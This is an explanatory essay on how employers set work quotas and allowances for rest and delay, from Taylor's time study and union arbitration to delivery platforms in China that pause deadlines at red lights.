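The department warns that some employers use a factor of 1.15 because they wrongly believe it provides the required 9 minutes, and it does not accept the result. A worker who makes 40 units an hour would earn about $3.83 with that factor, compared with $3.92 at the legal minimum. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to time people for 25 minutes and double the count, which builds in a 10-minute allowance without calculating a percentage.

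The same mistake makes a quota about 2.3% too high, so a target that should be 90 units an hour becomes 92. In the hypothetical warehouse from the earlier examples, an exactly average picker would then miss her quota on one shift in four instead of one in five.

The 15% is a legal minimum, not a measurement of what a particular job needs. Nine minutes an hour might be ample at a quiet assembly bench and far too little in a hot laundry with unreliable machines. The rule also covers only piece rates under section 14(c), so it does not require any allowance in an ordinary warehouse quota.

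### Britain divides by 1.2

Britain uses nearly the same arithmetic for a different purpose, in a rule for people who are paid by the piece and whose hours the employer does not know, such as some home workers. Employers must pay them either the minimum wage for every hour worked or a "fair rate" for each piece. To get the fair rate, according to the British government's guidance, *Minimum wage for different types of work*, the employer tests how many pieces workers complete in an hour, averages the results, divides the average by 1.2, and then divides the hourly minimum wage by the result.

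In the guidance's example, strawberry pickers average 24 kilograms an hour. Dividing that by 1.2 gives 20 kilograms. The minimum wage is £12.21 an hour, so the employer must pay at least £12.21 divided by 20, which rounds up to 62 pence per kilogram. A picker of average speed then earns £14.88 an hour, and anyone who picks at least 19.7 kilograms an hour earns at least the minimum wage.

Dividing output by 1.2 has the same effect as multiplying the time per piece by 1.2, the American factor for a 10-minute allowance. But the British government's stated reason for the division is to avoid putting new workers at a disadvantage while they are still slower than the others. The American employer times experienced people for 25 minutes of uninterrupted work and then adds time for the rest they missed. The British employer counts what a typical group completes in "a normal working hour", which may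 already include some rest and delay. So the divisor is mainly a margin for differences between people, and an employer who also used it to cover breaks and breakdowns would be counting the same margin twice.

A quota set with the same margin would protect most people most of the time. The hypothetical pickers average 100 units an hour, so the quota would be 100 divided by 1.2, or about 83. Only around 2% of them usually work slower than that, although bad days would still push about 12% of shifts below it.

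The British rule also requires the employer to test a group that is typical of the whole workforce, not just its fastest members. The tax authority's manual, *National Minimum Wage rates*, requires the tested workers to be doing the same task in similar circumstances, and the sample to be representative in both number and speed. It suggests that 10% of the workers might be a reasonable sample. If a case goes to court, the employer has to prove that the test was fair, so it must keep the records.

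That burden of proof is probably the most useful part of the British rule for other kinds of target. An Amazon picker who doubts her rate does not know who was measured to set it, or when. Under a similar rule, the company would have to show this.

The rule has gaps. The guidance lets an employer reuse a factory test when the same work moves to people's homes, which appears to conflict with the manual's requirement for similar circumstances, since a home worker may have worse light and a smaller table. A representative sample of current staff also does not correct for the people who have already left because they could not keep up.

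### Measuring delay instead of guessing it

An engineer can measure delay directly by standing on the floor all day and timing every interruption. Provost reports that ten working days of this usually gave enough information for a reasonable allowance. But the method was tedious and expensive, and engineers had no theory for deciding how long a study had to last.

In 1927 the British statistician L. H. C. Tippett introduced a less laborious method, which engineers now call work sampling. An observer looks at a worker at many random moments and each time notes only what the worker is doing, such as packing, waiting for parts or resting. The share of observations in each category estimates the share of time spent on it. One observer can cover many workers, and nobody has to be timed with a stopwatch.

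Suppose an observer makes 1,000 random observations and finds people waiting for a machine or for parts in 80 of them. The estimate is that delay takes 8% of the shift. For independent observations, its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0086

or a little under one percentage point. The true share is then probably between 6.3% and 9.7%, which is 30 to 47 minutes of an eight-hour shift. To narrow this to one point either way, the observer would need about 2,800 observations.

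Those figures are too optimistic if the observations come from only a few days. As with scans, observations from the same day are affected by the same breakdowns.

Delays also vary within the day. The handbook chapter advises observing the start and end of the shift, the minutes around lunch and coffee breaks, and the second and third shifts as well as the first. Suppose delays take up 20% of the first and last hours of an eight-hour shift, when people fetch equipment and clear up, and 5% of the six hours between. They average (2 × 20 + 6 × 5) ÷ 8 = 8.75% of the shift, or 42 minutes. An engineer who visits only in the middle of the shift will find 5% and allow 24 minutes. At night there may be no mechanic on duty, so a breakdown that takes ten minutes to fix by day could last an hour.

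Observing at fixed intervals is easier to plan than observing at random, but it can give misleading results if the work also repeats at regular intervals. If a machine needs refilling every ten minutes and the observer visits every ten minutes, the observer could see every refill or none.

Provost tested the methods against each other with the help of Lockheed, the aircraft company. He filmed eight workers for eight hours at 25 frames a minute, for a total of 12,000 frames, and used the complete film as the true record. During filming, an engineer on the floor noted every two minutes what the workers were doing. Checking the film every two minutes came closest to the true record, followed by checking randomly chosen frames and then by the engineer's notes.

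The engineer and the best film sample used the same interval, so the interval does not explain the engineer's errors. They probably came from misjudged or misrecorded observations. Film of eight workers for one shift is not enough to show that regular sampling is generally better than random sampling, and random sampling might have done better on a job with a stronger rhythm.

Work sampling would complement scan records, which show exactly how long each gap lasted but not why it happened. Sampling gives the reasons for a small share of moments, so an employer who used both could estimate how much of the "time off task" in a building is spent waiting.

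Long stoppages don't belong in the allowance. If one lasts, say, 30 minutes, the handbook chapter recommends that the worker clock out of the job, record when the stoppage starts and ends, and do something else in the meantime. The labour codes that Amazon staff enter by hand have a similar purpose. Recording rare, long stoppages separately keeps them from inflating the allowance on ordinary days, but only if workers can record them easily and managers believe the entries.

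Conditions change after a study, so the chapter also suggests having each delay allowance expire after a set period, such as two years, when the engineer has to measure it again.

Engineers can add a contingency allowance for a temporary problem with a task or its equipment, such as a batch of cardboard that keeps tearing. The King Saud slides cap this allowance at 5% but give no reason for that figure. A cap makes sense if the firm fixes the problem soon, but it does not reduce the time lost when a problem takes up 12% of the shift. Some firms also give learning allowances to new staff and training allowances to the people who teach them. A training allowance would have helped the Amazon trainer whose record showed him "doing nothing".

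### Minutes or percentages

Employers normally apply all of these allowances as a percentage of the time per piece. A faster worker makes more pieces and so gets more allowance, although she needs no more time in the toilet than a slower colleague and a broken conveyor stops both for just as long.

Das (1990), in *Personal, Unavoidable Delay, and Fatigue Allowances for Setting Performance Standards*, argued for allowing a fixed number of minutes per shift for personal needs and delay. The employer would measure this time by work sampling for each department or group of similar jobs. The fatigue allowance would stay a percentage, because fatigue depends on how hard a person works, but it would apply only to manual time.

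In a hypothetical bonus scheme, the employer pays each person for the standard minutes of work they complete. Personal needs and delay take 48 minutes of a 480-minute shift, so everybody works for 432 minutes.

- A worker at 125% of normal pace completes 432 × 1.25 = 540 normal minutes of work. With a percentage allowance she gets credit for 540 ÷ 0.9 = 600 minutes. With fixed minutes she gets 540 + 48 = 588.
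- At exactly normal pace, both methods give 480 minutes.
- A worker at 80% of normal pace completes 345.6 normal minutes. The percentage method gives her 384 minutes and the fixed method gives her 393.6.

Das compared this approach with two others and found that it would save a company a substantial amount in direct labour costs. In the example, the saving comes from fast workers, whose pay falls by 2%, while slow workers gain a little. The saving would be largest in firms where most people beat the standard, and such firms are common if the standard is as easy as the King Saud slides suggest.

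When a quota includes an allowance for delay, workers can also check it much more easily if it is a fixed number of minutes than if it is a percentage built into the time per box. If an employer subtracts 48 minutes from the shift and publishes the remaining 432 as working time, a worker who lost 90 minutes to a stopped conveyor can see at once that the allowance did not cover it.

The proposal for fatigue is weaker. Das acknowledged that physiological measurements could give a scientific figure but thought companies might lack the staff or expertise to make them, and advised using reliable values from the literature consistently. Consistency makes a standard fairer between departments but doesn't make the values correct, and the ILO's points came from a consulting firm.

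### Do allowances loosen a standard?

Employers have objected that allowances give away time. Provost reports that an engineer named Bellows told a conference on time study that an allowance set too high is a gift to the employee and a direct cost to the management. The complaint had some basis, because engineers also used allowances to hide mistakes in the rest of the study, and some of the percentages came from union contracts.

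Bellows also argued that low allowances hurt morale and reduce the incentive to work, so production suffers. Workers have no reason to try for a bonus they cannot reach. Suppose the packer loses time equal to 15% of her working time, but the engineer allows only 5%. Her target is 95 boxes an hour, but at normal pace she can fill only 87. She falls 9% short every day, and the employer gets no extra boxes unless she works faster than normal to make up for the delays.

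Setting the allowance too high costs the employer less than the lower target suggests. Each extra percentage point lowers the packer's target by about three-quarters of a box an hour, but her output falls by that much only if she stops working when she reaches the target. On a piece rate the cost is more direct, because the employer pays slightly more for every box.

Most of the disagreement is about how large the allowance should be, and for delay, engineers can measure this with a work sampling study. If a warehouse finds that its pickers spend 8% of the shift waiting, it can also repair the conveyor that holds them up, measure again and lower the allowance without asking anyone to work faster.

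## What disputes over quotas have shown

An allowance that looks reasonable in a table can still fail on the shop floor, and the people who have to meet the target are usually the first to find out. For more than a century, workers have gone on strike over standards, sent observers to watch the engineers and asked arbitrators to time the job again. Because workers don't strike over standards that work, these disputes can't show how often standards go wrong, but they do show how standards fail.

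### Taylor's percentages

Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, conceded that the percentages for rest and unavoidable delay seem at first the hardest part of a job to measure, but insisted that engineers could study them "with about the same accuracy as the others". His formula for moving earth by wheelbarrow combines the times for filling the barrow, wheeling it, tipping it and walking back with P, the percentage of a day needed for rest and necessary delays. To find P, the observer recorded a labourer's total time, including pauses, as well as the times for the separate movements.

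The weak point was that Taylor preferred to time only "first-class men" working at their best. He thought it easy to calculate afterwards how far an average man would fall short. He estimated that a first-class man could usually do two to four times as much as an average one, at a pace he could keep up for years without harming his health. But the amount of rest a strong man needs is a poor guide to how much a weaker man needs.

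Taylor then set the task well above average performance, in almost all cases at a level that took a first-class man's best effort, and paid a large premium for reaching it. He wrote that the exact level should depend largely on the local labour market. An employer in Philadelphia, which had plenty of good workers, should aim for the highest standard, while one in a small country town might be wise to aim lower. The work was the same in both places, so part of the target reflected how easily the employer could replace people who missed it.

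He was more careful about other conditions. He warned that an observer's work was useless if there was doubt about even one of them, down to the number of helpers or the length of a bolt. He admitted that he and his assistant had thrown away months of observations because they had failed to note some seemingly unimportant detail. He also wanted the instruction card to show the best possible time next to the time allowed. In his example, the proper time for a job is 65 minutes, but a worker doing it for the first time earns the bonus if he finishes within 108. Unlike Amazon's pickers, this worker can see how much slack he has.

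Taylor's most famous target, about 45 tons of pig iron per man per day, had a weaker basis. Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World* describes the experiments behind it as poorly controlled and the target as four times the labourers' average output. But Taylor, unlike the labourers, had a convincing figure to show managers.

### A strike against the stopwatch

The dispute at Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, began before there was a figure to dispute. According to Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action*, a walkout started there in 1911 when a foundry worker refused to work against a stopwatch. Army officers had already tried Taylor's methods in some of their arsenals with little resistance, according to a Swedish essay, *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020). But the man timing work in the Watertown foundry was neither an officer nor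 an expert moulder, so the moulders had reason to doubt that he would recognise everything that slowed them down.

The dispute reached Congress, which settled it without deciding whether any particular time was right. From 1914–15 it funded the Army, the Navy and the Post Office on condition that no manager drew a salary while timing a government employee's work with a stopwatch, and that no employee received a bonus for output. Joiner and Kennedy (1942), in *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, quote the condition as still in force.

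A ban like this protects people from careless time studies, but it also rules out careful ones. The arsenals still expected a certain amount of work, and managers could no longer time a job to check whether a foreman was expecting too much.

### How much of time study was judgement

At hearings in April 1914, unions and managers gave a federal commission on industrial unrest contradictory accounts of scientific management, so the commission asked the economist Robert Hoxie to compare the claims with the practice. Robert Valentine assisted him for the employers' side and John Frey for the unions. Over more than a year they examined 35 workshops and consulting firms. Taylor or other leaders of the movement had recommended almost all the workshops as the best examples.

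Hoxie's team counted 17 sources of variation in how engineers timed jobs and set tasks, any one of which could greatly change the result. The team called the methods "the special sport of individual judgment and opinion". It did not estimate how much of a typical standard came from judgement.

The investigators came across no fatigue studies. Most of the time-study men seemed either indifferent to fatigue or ignorant of it, and only one workshop had regular rest periods on any scale. So even in the places Taylor's movement was proudest of, they found nobody studying the percentages that he thought engineers could measure as accurately as anything else.

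The time-study men earned little more than a good mechanic and had hardly any say in how the shop ran. Hoxie's team expected managers to reply that carefully studying every variation in a complicated task would cost more than the profit on it. That was a fair answer in 1915. Scanners have since made timing very cheap, but finding out why a task took as long as it did still costs money.

Targets that employers set by guesswork can be lenient. The team had a strong impression that most workers in these shops did not have to work too fast, although it found clear exceptions, particularly among girls and women.

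Critics questioned whether the inquiry was fair. *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a Japanese study by 廣瀬 (Hirose), points out that Hoxie's 1915 book was not the commission's official report. The commissioners split, and only the chairman and the three labour members signed the document that summarised Hoxie's findings. That summary was harsher than the book, which criticised what the shops did but reserved judgement on Taylor's ideas. One reviewer, Charles Mixter, complained that both of Hoxie's assistants were really labour men and that Hoxie had tested Taylor's principles in shops that did not follow them. The complaint about the shops is weak, since the movement's leaders had recommended them. The complaint about the assistants might matter for general conclusions about workers' lack of a voice. It matters less for the finding that the shops did no fatigue studies, which any of the firms could have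 refuted by producing one.

### Rest inside a unit that nobody could check

The consultant Charles Bedaux sold employers a system that appeared to deal with fatigue by building rest into the unit of work. World Socialist Movement's *“Bedaux” and the Workers*, a 1930s article hostile to the system, explains that each unit, called a B, stood for one minute, part work and part rest. The normal rate was 60 Bs an hour, and Bedaux's engineers decided how many Bs each job was worth.

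The packer from the earlier examples shows why this was hard to dispute. Her box takes 36 seconds at an ordinary pace, and a rest allowance of 5.4 seconds brings that to 41.4 seconds, or 0.69 of a B. At 60 Bs an hour, she has to fill 87 boxes. If an engineer cut her rest to two seconds, a box would be worth 0.63 of a B and she would have to fill 95. She would see only that 0.69 had become 0.63, and could not tell whether the engineer had timed her again, changed his rating of her pace or taken away most of her rest.

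Bedaux's company kept its method of calculation secret. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, investigated and concluded that there was no scientific way to do the calculation, because it would require measuring both physical and mental effort in complex and changing conditions.

According to the same article, the engineers sometimes did not know the conditions in a particular factory and set times that were difficult or unworkable. If the workers resisted successfully, the engineers investigated again and made the times easier. Protest therefore revealed conditions the engineers had missed, and workers too timid to protest would have been stuck with the wrong times. The bonus rules also made it harder to complain. A worker received only 75% of the normal rate for each B above 60, and the rest went to indirect staff, including foremen, so the first person she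 would complain to about a tight time earned more when she worked faster.

The article is partisan, but Joiner and Kennedy heard a similar complaint from American workers, who found it hard to check their pay against their output when a formula used units such as the "B-hour". The workers suspected that complicated formulas hid cuts in their rates.

Strikes against the Bedaux system broke out in Norwich, Wolverhampton, Birmingham and elsewhere in England. At Wolsey, a hosiery firm in Leicestershire, a strike mainly by women lasted about seven weeks in 1931 and 1932. Newitt's *1931 – 1932: The Bedaux Strike at Wolsey* describes how strikers at one factory came in to work and spent their time singing. The TUC reported that unions had won concessions in many places, but it saw no enthusiasm for the system even where workers had accepted a modified version.

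Employers had reason to buy Bedaux's system, since his company reported that output per worker had often risen by 50 to 75%, while workers' earnings rose by 10 to 20%. These figures do not show how much of the extra output came from better organisation and how much from faster work, which is what a worker with a new target would most want to know.

### Unions check the numbers

By the 1940s many American unions had stopped trying to abolish time study and were bargaining over how engineers did it. For Joiner and Kennedy's report, the bureau's staff visited 66 plants in 18 industries in the winter of 1940–41. The workers they interviewed knew that engineers added allowances for delay, fatigue and personal time, and considered these allowances arbitrary. They had also seen engineers time jobs in secret, or bring in an unusually fast worker for the study.

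Some union contracts tried to close these gaps:

- A contract in the car parts industry required engineers to include the time for fetching supplies and for oiling and cleaning equipment, plus a percentage for such contingencies, plus 10% for personal needs. If an operator could not meet a rate, the company had to time the job again, and any correction applied retroactively.
- A contract in the rubber industry gave workers and the union access to every time standard and to the method behind it. Workers received extra time for output they lost through causes outside their control, and a guaranteed rate of pay during breakdowns.
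- In some plants, the union could send an observer when the company restudied a disputed rate, and the observer could object if the conditions were "too perfect".

The car parts clause still relied on a percentage set by bargaining rather than measurement, but it added a remedy for a wrong figure. The rubber clause let workers see where its figure came from.

Honest John's *Three years' hard labour* (1974) describes a strike by some 650 press operators at a British Leyland car plant in Swindon, who wanted an extra 65 seconds of relief time a day to compensate for monotony. They already had four minutes, made up of 1.62 minutes of personal time, 1.30 minutes to recover from fatigue and 65 seconds to sit down after a long spell on their feet. Four minutes a day would be only a sixth of the usual 5% allowance for personal needs alone, so the figures may have been hourly. The men wanted extra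 time for dull work, but under the handbook chapter on time standards they would have been compensated through wages instead.

Many union leaders did not want to help set standards. They thought workers would lose confidence in a union that had agreed to a bad rate, and that an official who had approved a rate could hardly challenge it later. Employers were often reluctant to announce new rates in advance, because a rate for an unfamiliar job always seems too tight until people have practised. Both sides' concerns were reasonable, and a trial period followed by a right of appeal addresses most of them.

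### Borrowed times for the post

Engineers later found a way to set standards without timing anybody. In methods-time measurement (MTM), they split a job into tiny motions and add up standard times for them from published tables. William Gomberg argued in a 1979 conference chapter, *Arbitration of Wage Incentives*, that somebody had already rated the people whose motions went into the tables. Although MTM appears to remove the engineer's judgement of whether a worker is fast or slow, he thought the rating was merely hidden from everyone but the experts. Gomberg had spoken for labour at an arbitrators' conference in 1957 and later became a professor and an arbitrator.

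In the 1970s, the US Postal Service tried to set work standards for letter carriers from MTM values. Its contract with the carriers' union required any standard to be "fair, reasonable and equitable", and the union hired Gomberg as its expert. In August 1976 the arbitrator, Sylvester Garrett, ruled that the Postal Service could not use the MTM values without the union's agreement and had to carry out adequate studies of the carriers' own work. Garrett could not review the studies behind the MTM tables, and he rejected a notion of "normal" pace that took no account of what letter carriers do.

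The union's side also argued that the carriers' existing pace must count as fair, because the parties had signed a contract without changing it. Garrett rejected this argument because the contract expressly allowed the Postal Service to introduce new standards. The employer could therefore raise the target, but only on evidence from the job itself. A warehouse that buys a model trained on other companies' warehouses would have trouble meeting that requirement.

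Gomberg was hardly neutral in the postal case, but he was frank about unions, his former side. He warned arbitrators that a union's demand for a fair standard can conceal a claim for higher pay, and recalled that American unions used this tactic to get around wage controls in the Second World War.

### An arbitrator with a stopwatch

Milton Rubin, another arbitrator in the same chapter, gives the most detailed account of what standards miss. He settled disputes by going to the plant, asking the company for its original observation sheets, watching the job and usually timing it himself. He also wanted the company to present its case first, although the union had brought the complaint, because only the company could explain how it had built the standard.

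He often found that engineers had not stayed long enough. Some knew their plant so well that they needed only a short study, but many had missed work that did not recur in every cycle, such as positioning raw material at the start of a shift. So he advised arbitrators to be on site for the start and end of the shift, even at 6 a.m. or 11 p.m.

Suppose the packer has to spend six minutes fetching cardboard every two hours. An engineer who watches her for 20 minutes at a random time has a 78% chance of missing this completely. If he does, and nothing else in the standard allows for it, her target will be about 5% too high on every shift, however precisely he timed the boxes.

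In another case Rubin examined a standard for order picking in a large warehouse. Representatives of both sides followed him through the aisles, and by the end everybody could see that the average time per item was out of date. The shelving, the mix of stock and the sizes of the orders had all changed since the company set it. The original study may have been accurate when it was done, which would explain why nobody had noticed the problem.

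The condition was even easier to overlook in a cold store where pickers collected ice cream orders at temperatures below zero. Two crews took turns, half an hour inside and half an hour out, so each worked in the cold for only four hours of a shift. Rubin went in with them, but his watch froze and he had to judge without it. He found that the company's target was feasible. He also noticed that the crews were losing at least a quarter of their time in the cold because only one door was open and people had to queue to get in and out.

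The company opened a second door for leaving, and production rose measurably. An engineer could instead have recorded the queue as an unavoidable delay and added an allowance. The queue had taken up at least a quarter of each crew's time, so removing it entirely could have increased picking by up to a third, or more if the loss was larger. A worker who complains about a target may therefore be pointing to a delay that costs the employer more than the allowance would.

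Rubin also reports that his own timing never matched the company's exactly, and that the parties typically agreed to treat a result within 5 or 10% either way as confirming the standard. With a 10% margin, any result from 37.3 to 45.5 seconds would confirm the packer's standard of 41.4 seconds a box. The company's target of 87 boxes an hour would stand if the arbitrator's study came out anywhere from 79 to 97 boxes.

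This margin is a convention, not an experimental result, and unions did not always accept it. When back pay had built up over a long period, a union might insist on correcting even a small error. But the convention came from people who had experience timing the same job twice. If two competent studies can differ by 5%, an employer learns almost nothing about a worker's effort when she reaches 99.6% of her target. The Amazon picker was counted as underperforming at that level. This is one argument for the tolerance bands that some employers now put around a target.

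### Judging a standard by its results

The American steel industry found a way to settle disputes over work standards without deciding whose time measurements were right. US Steel had argued that a reasonable method, fairly applied, must produce a fair standard, according to Alfred Dybeck, a lawyer who chaired the permanent board that arbitrated between the company and the United Steelworkers. The board replied in 1954 that this would mean accepting "engineering infallibility". It preferred to look at what people actually earned under a standard over a representative period.

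Workers on these schemes earned extra for output above a base level. If engineers expected workers to earn 30% above the base rate under a new standard, and the workers earned only 5% more, the board could infer that the standard was unfair unless somebody showed otherwise. If engineers expected 25% and workers earned 80 to 100% more, the standard was too loose. The board did not need to know in advance which condition the engineers had left out in either case.

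An arbitration award in 1969 turned this into guidelines for much of the industry. Under them, jobs that directly affected output should offer a chance to earn 135% of base pay. The arbitrators treated this as an opportunity, not a guarantee, and listed reasons actual earnings might differ, including the crew's skill and experience, equipment efficiency, changes in product mix, and seasonal variations in operating conditions. US Steel's contract already required the company to adjust a standard when conditions changed, a rule that would have helped the pickers in Rubin's warehouse.

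The test assumes that people respond fully to the incentive, so it can mislead if they hold back output for fear of a higher target. It can also make a harsh standard look fair if slower workers have already left and only the faster ones' earnings are counted. But an employer can apply it to quotas set by software without examining the model. If a company expects average workers to beat a quota by 30% and they barely reach it over a representative few months, the quota is suspect, whatever data the model used.

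### The case for a measured standard

Employers had a good argument for measuring work, and their opponents accepted parts of it. Taylor's main complaint was that employers and foremen had no idea how long jobs should take. A foreman's guess and a time study both involve judgement, but the time study leaves observation sheets that others can examine.

Hoxie's team agreed that time study, when properly directed, promised fairer results than ordinary methods. They found that rough and arbitrary discipline was less common in Taylor-style shops than in comparable shops without unions, and that where managers had set tasks generously, people mostly worked without close supervision. Joiner and Kennedy noted that when consultants thoroughly reorganised a factory, output and earnings could rise without much extra effort from workers. Where management stayed inefficient, savings came only from making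 people work faster.

At one site in Rubin's cases, the contract banned work standards and required only a "fair day's work" from each employee. Managers still warned and disciplined people for producing too little, and Rubin had to compare many other jobs to decide whether they were right. Workers were still held to a quota, but it was unstated, so those accused of missing it had no definite number to challenge.

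Rubin also met company engineers who asked him to rule only on whether a standard was loose enough. They promised to stand by their figure even if his own study supported a tighter one. Rubin suspected that some of them were protecting themselves from criticism by their managers, but he thought the policy responsible and believed it won workers' confidence. The policy removes one risk of complaining, because a worker who asks for a second study cannot end up with a higher target.

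### Woolworths and Shanghai

In November 2024 more than 1,500 workers walked out of warehouses that supply Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, for 17 days. The dispute was over pay and a "coaching and productivity framework", under which the company compared each worker's speed with an engineered standard and expected them to reach 100% of it. The United Workers Union argued that people of different ages and abilities could not all work at one speed. The company replied that the standards were fair and that it took account of reasons for slower work, such as an injury.

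The dispute was over differences between workers, which a single standard leaves out by design. The engineers kept their standard, but by the union's account the strikers won a settlement that stopped the company from disciplining workers over their speed under the framework. This is a practical compromise when neither side can show what the right figure is for a particular person.

Couriers' targets are harder to dispute because they change with every order. An arbitrator can time a packer's task again but cannot recreate the traffic during a past delivery. A 2025 agreement in Shanghai on delivery algorithms, which assign orders and set deadlines, therefore covers the rule for setting deadlines instead of any single deadline. China has only one legal trade union federation, which the Communist Party leads, so couriers there have less independent power to enforce an agreement than the Woolworths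 strikers had. To dispute a late delivery, a courier also needs access to records of how much time the software allowed for rain, a slow kitchen or a locked gate.

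## Adjusting a target for weather, heat, fatigue and breakdowns

A rule for setting deadlines, like the one in the Shanghai agreement, has to account for each day's traffic and weather. A fixed percentage allowance cannot adjust to conditions that change by the hour. With a 15% allowance, the packer from the earlier examples has about eight minutes an hour for rest and delay, whether the conveyor runs the whole time or stops for twenty minutes.

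An employer can make a target follow conditions in four ways:

- predict the effect, by estimating in advance how much rain or heat will slow people down and easing the target by that much
- measure the delay as it happens and credit the worker with the lost time
- calculate the target by several methods and use the most generous result
- suspend the target, so that for a while nobody suffers for missing it

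Chinese food delivery platforms have tried all four since 2020, on millions of riders, and each has failed in its own way.

### Eight minutes, then four estimates

Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, sets a time limit for each order and penalises riders who exceed it. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 riders, into how they broke traffic laws to meet ever shorter limits. Two days after the story spread, Meituan announced that it would add eight minutes to allow for lifts and for slowing down at junctions, as Zhang and Hu reported in *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash over risky conditions*. It also promised longer times or no new orders in bad weather.

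Adding eight minutes to every delivery has the same fault as adding a percentage. It is more than a rider needs for a nearby ground-floor flat, but may not cover the wait for a lift in an office tower at noon. Riders also can't tell whether the estimate those minutes are added to has changed unless the platform publishes it. Meituan's rival Ele.me let customers choose to wait up to ten minutes longer, which made a rider's extra time depend on the customer's patience instead of the weather.

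A year later, after seven government agencies had called for more relaxed deadlines, Meituan disclosed more of its method. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the software calculates four times for each order and uses the longest:

1. a machine learning model's prediction from the order's details and local supply and demand
2. a time based on the city's geography, traffic and, in 2021, pandemic controls
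3. the sum of the usual times for each step, including the restaurant's cooking and the rides to the restaurant and the customer
4. a time based mainly on distance

Suppose a delivery really takes 30 minutes, and each of four estimates is off by a random amount, typically four minutes. Any one estimate is too short half the time. If the errors are independent, all four are too short for only one order in 16, so using the longest estimate protects riders well against errors specific to one method.

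If a storm adds eight minutes and none of the four methods accounts for it, each estimate has about a 2% chance of being long enough, and even the longest is too short for about 91% of orders. Even in fine weather, all four are probably too short more often than one time in 16, because estimates that rely on the same records tend to be wrong together. Meituan seems to have known that the four estimates didn't cover everything, since it was also working on extra time for holiday rushes, extreme weather and slow restaurants.

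### A cap on the assumed speed

In August 2026 Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD Food Delivery announced new timing rules at a meeting with regulators from Beijing and Shanghai. One rule, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), limits the average speed that the platforms assume to 15 kilometres an hour. A three-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at that speed, compared with just over seven at 25 kilometres an hour.

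The cap matters because the records of past trips include some by riders who sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic. A model that learns from those records will predict times that a law-abiding rider cannot match. The cap overrides those predictions without anyone having to clean the data.

A cap on speed does not correct errors in the measured distance. Caixin noted in 2021 that riders often received routes that were unrealistic or unsafe. If the software measures three kilometres along a route that goes the wrong way up a one-way street, but the legal route is four kilometres, a rider travelling at 15 kilometres an hour needs 16 minutes and gets 12.

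The platforms also promised to allow more time in bad weather and on difficult roads, and to stop counting restaurants' delays against a rider's service score. They published no figures for the weather extension, so a rider in a storm cannot check whether it was long enough.

### Stopping the clock at a red light

Red lights are the one delay that Meituan first predicted and later measured. In January 2022, a Beijing rider named Li Du suggested that the system add time for the lights on each route. By April, Meituan was estimating the waits from maps and past data and adding them in advance, according to Caijing's *美团“等灯停表”试点征求骑手建议* (2026). The company did not show riders these estimates prominently because they contained errors. Some Beijing lights stay red for three minutes, so the wait on a particular trip can be far from the average.

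On 31 July 2026 Meituan and the traffic police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, started measuring the waits instead. The system works as follows:

1. The police send the platform the live state of each traffic light.
2. The app compares this with the rider's position, direction and route to establish whether the rider is waiting at that light.
3. While the rider waits, the app records the time and displays a notice.
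4. When the order is complete, the software adds the total to the latest permitted delivery time. The rider doesn't have to appeal.

A wait at a red light rightly counts towards every order the rider is carrying, because it delays them all. CCTV News's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026) describes a Suzhou rider who got an extra 2 minutes 9 seconds for one order and four minutes for the next.

Meituan's time credits for red lights are mostly small. IT之家's *美团“红灯停表”单均补时63秒登上热搜，已覆盖1847万笔订单* (2026) reports an average of 63 seconds on 25.86 million orders by 12 November, and also gives a Meituan figure of 62 seconds on 18.47 million orders. The average in Beijing was 45 seconds, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026).

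Those seconds may not give riders more time overall. CCTV points out that the old time limits already included the average wait at red lights, and it is unclear whether Meituan removed that average when it began to credit actual waits. Even if it did, the change protects riders from unusually long waits. Suppose the old limit included one minute for lights. A rider who met only green lights had a minute to spare, while one who waited three minutes was two minutes short. With measured waits, neither gains nor loses time, and the second rider no longer faces a penalty for two minutes of red light.

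### What the sensors miss

To get the credit, riders must have Meituan's own navigation switched on, and many experienced riders never use it because they know the streets. Meituan says it needs this to know which way a rider intends to go. 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， "红灯停表"上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026) quotes the project's manager on a junction where the light is red for going straight and green for turning left. If a rider hesitates there and then turns left, the system cannot tell whether to credit the pause.

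Not every junction in the pilot areas sends data. Riders can appeal for the missing time if a blocked signal or faulty device spoils the record, as a Beijing regulator explained in CCTV News's *从比速度转向比质量* (2026).

The larger problem is that much of a rider's delay happens away from the road. CCTV followed a rider in Wuxi, another city with the system, who reached a customer's door with three minutes left and had to phone repeatedly before anyone answered. The system gave him an extra 1 minute 29 seconds for red lights but nothing for the phone calls. Slow kitchens and locked gates cause similar delays. CCTV warns that riders who try to make up that time on the road will take the old risks again.

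The countdown on the screen may also keep riders under pressure. At a meeting with riders in Beijing, an academic argued that a clock still running down could weaken the benefit of the extra time, according to 快科技's *外卖小哥首批“红灯停表”体验出炉* (2026). Riders need to see the extra time while it can still affect how they ride, but at launch the app added it up only at the end.

Taobao Flash favours longer time limits overall. It told Xinhua that algorithms should allow for stairs and lifts as well as traffic lights, and that each order should have a minimum time so that platforms cannot compete by cutting it. Some cities are testing a 30-minute minimum. A longer limit covers delays that no sensor detects, but it is too generous for easy orders and can still be too short for very difficult ones. If the minimum binds every platform, a company that gives its riders more time also doesn't lose customers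 to a faster rival.

An employer can combine the two approaches by adding time for the delays it can measure and leaving a margin for the rest. JD comes close to this. One of its riders told Beijing Daily (*“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”*, 2026) that the company pauses the clock at red lights and waives the penalty for orders less than seven minutes late.

### Five days without a deadline

Some conditions are so unusual that neither a prediction nor a sensor is much use. In November 2026, police closed or restricted roads in part of Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Meituan excused every late order in the whole city from 16 to 20 November, and also excused cancelled orders in three central districts if traffic had caused the cancellation, according to 东方财富网's *美团明确：11月16日至20日 深圳全城骑手订单超时免责* (2026).

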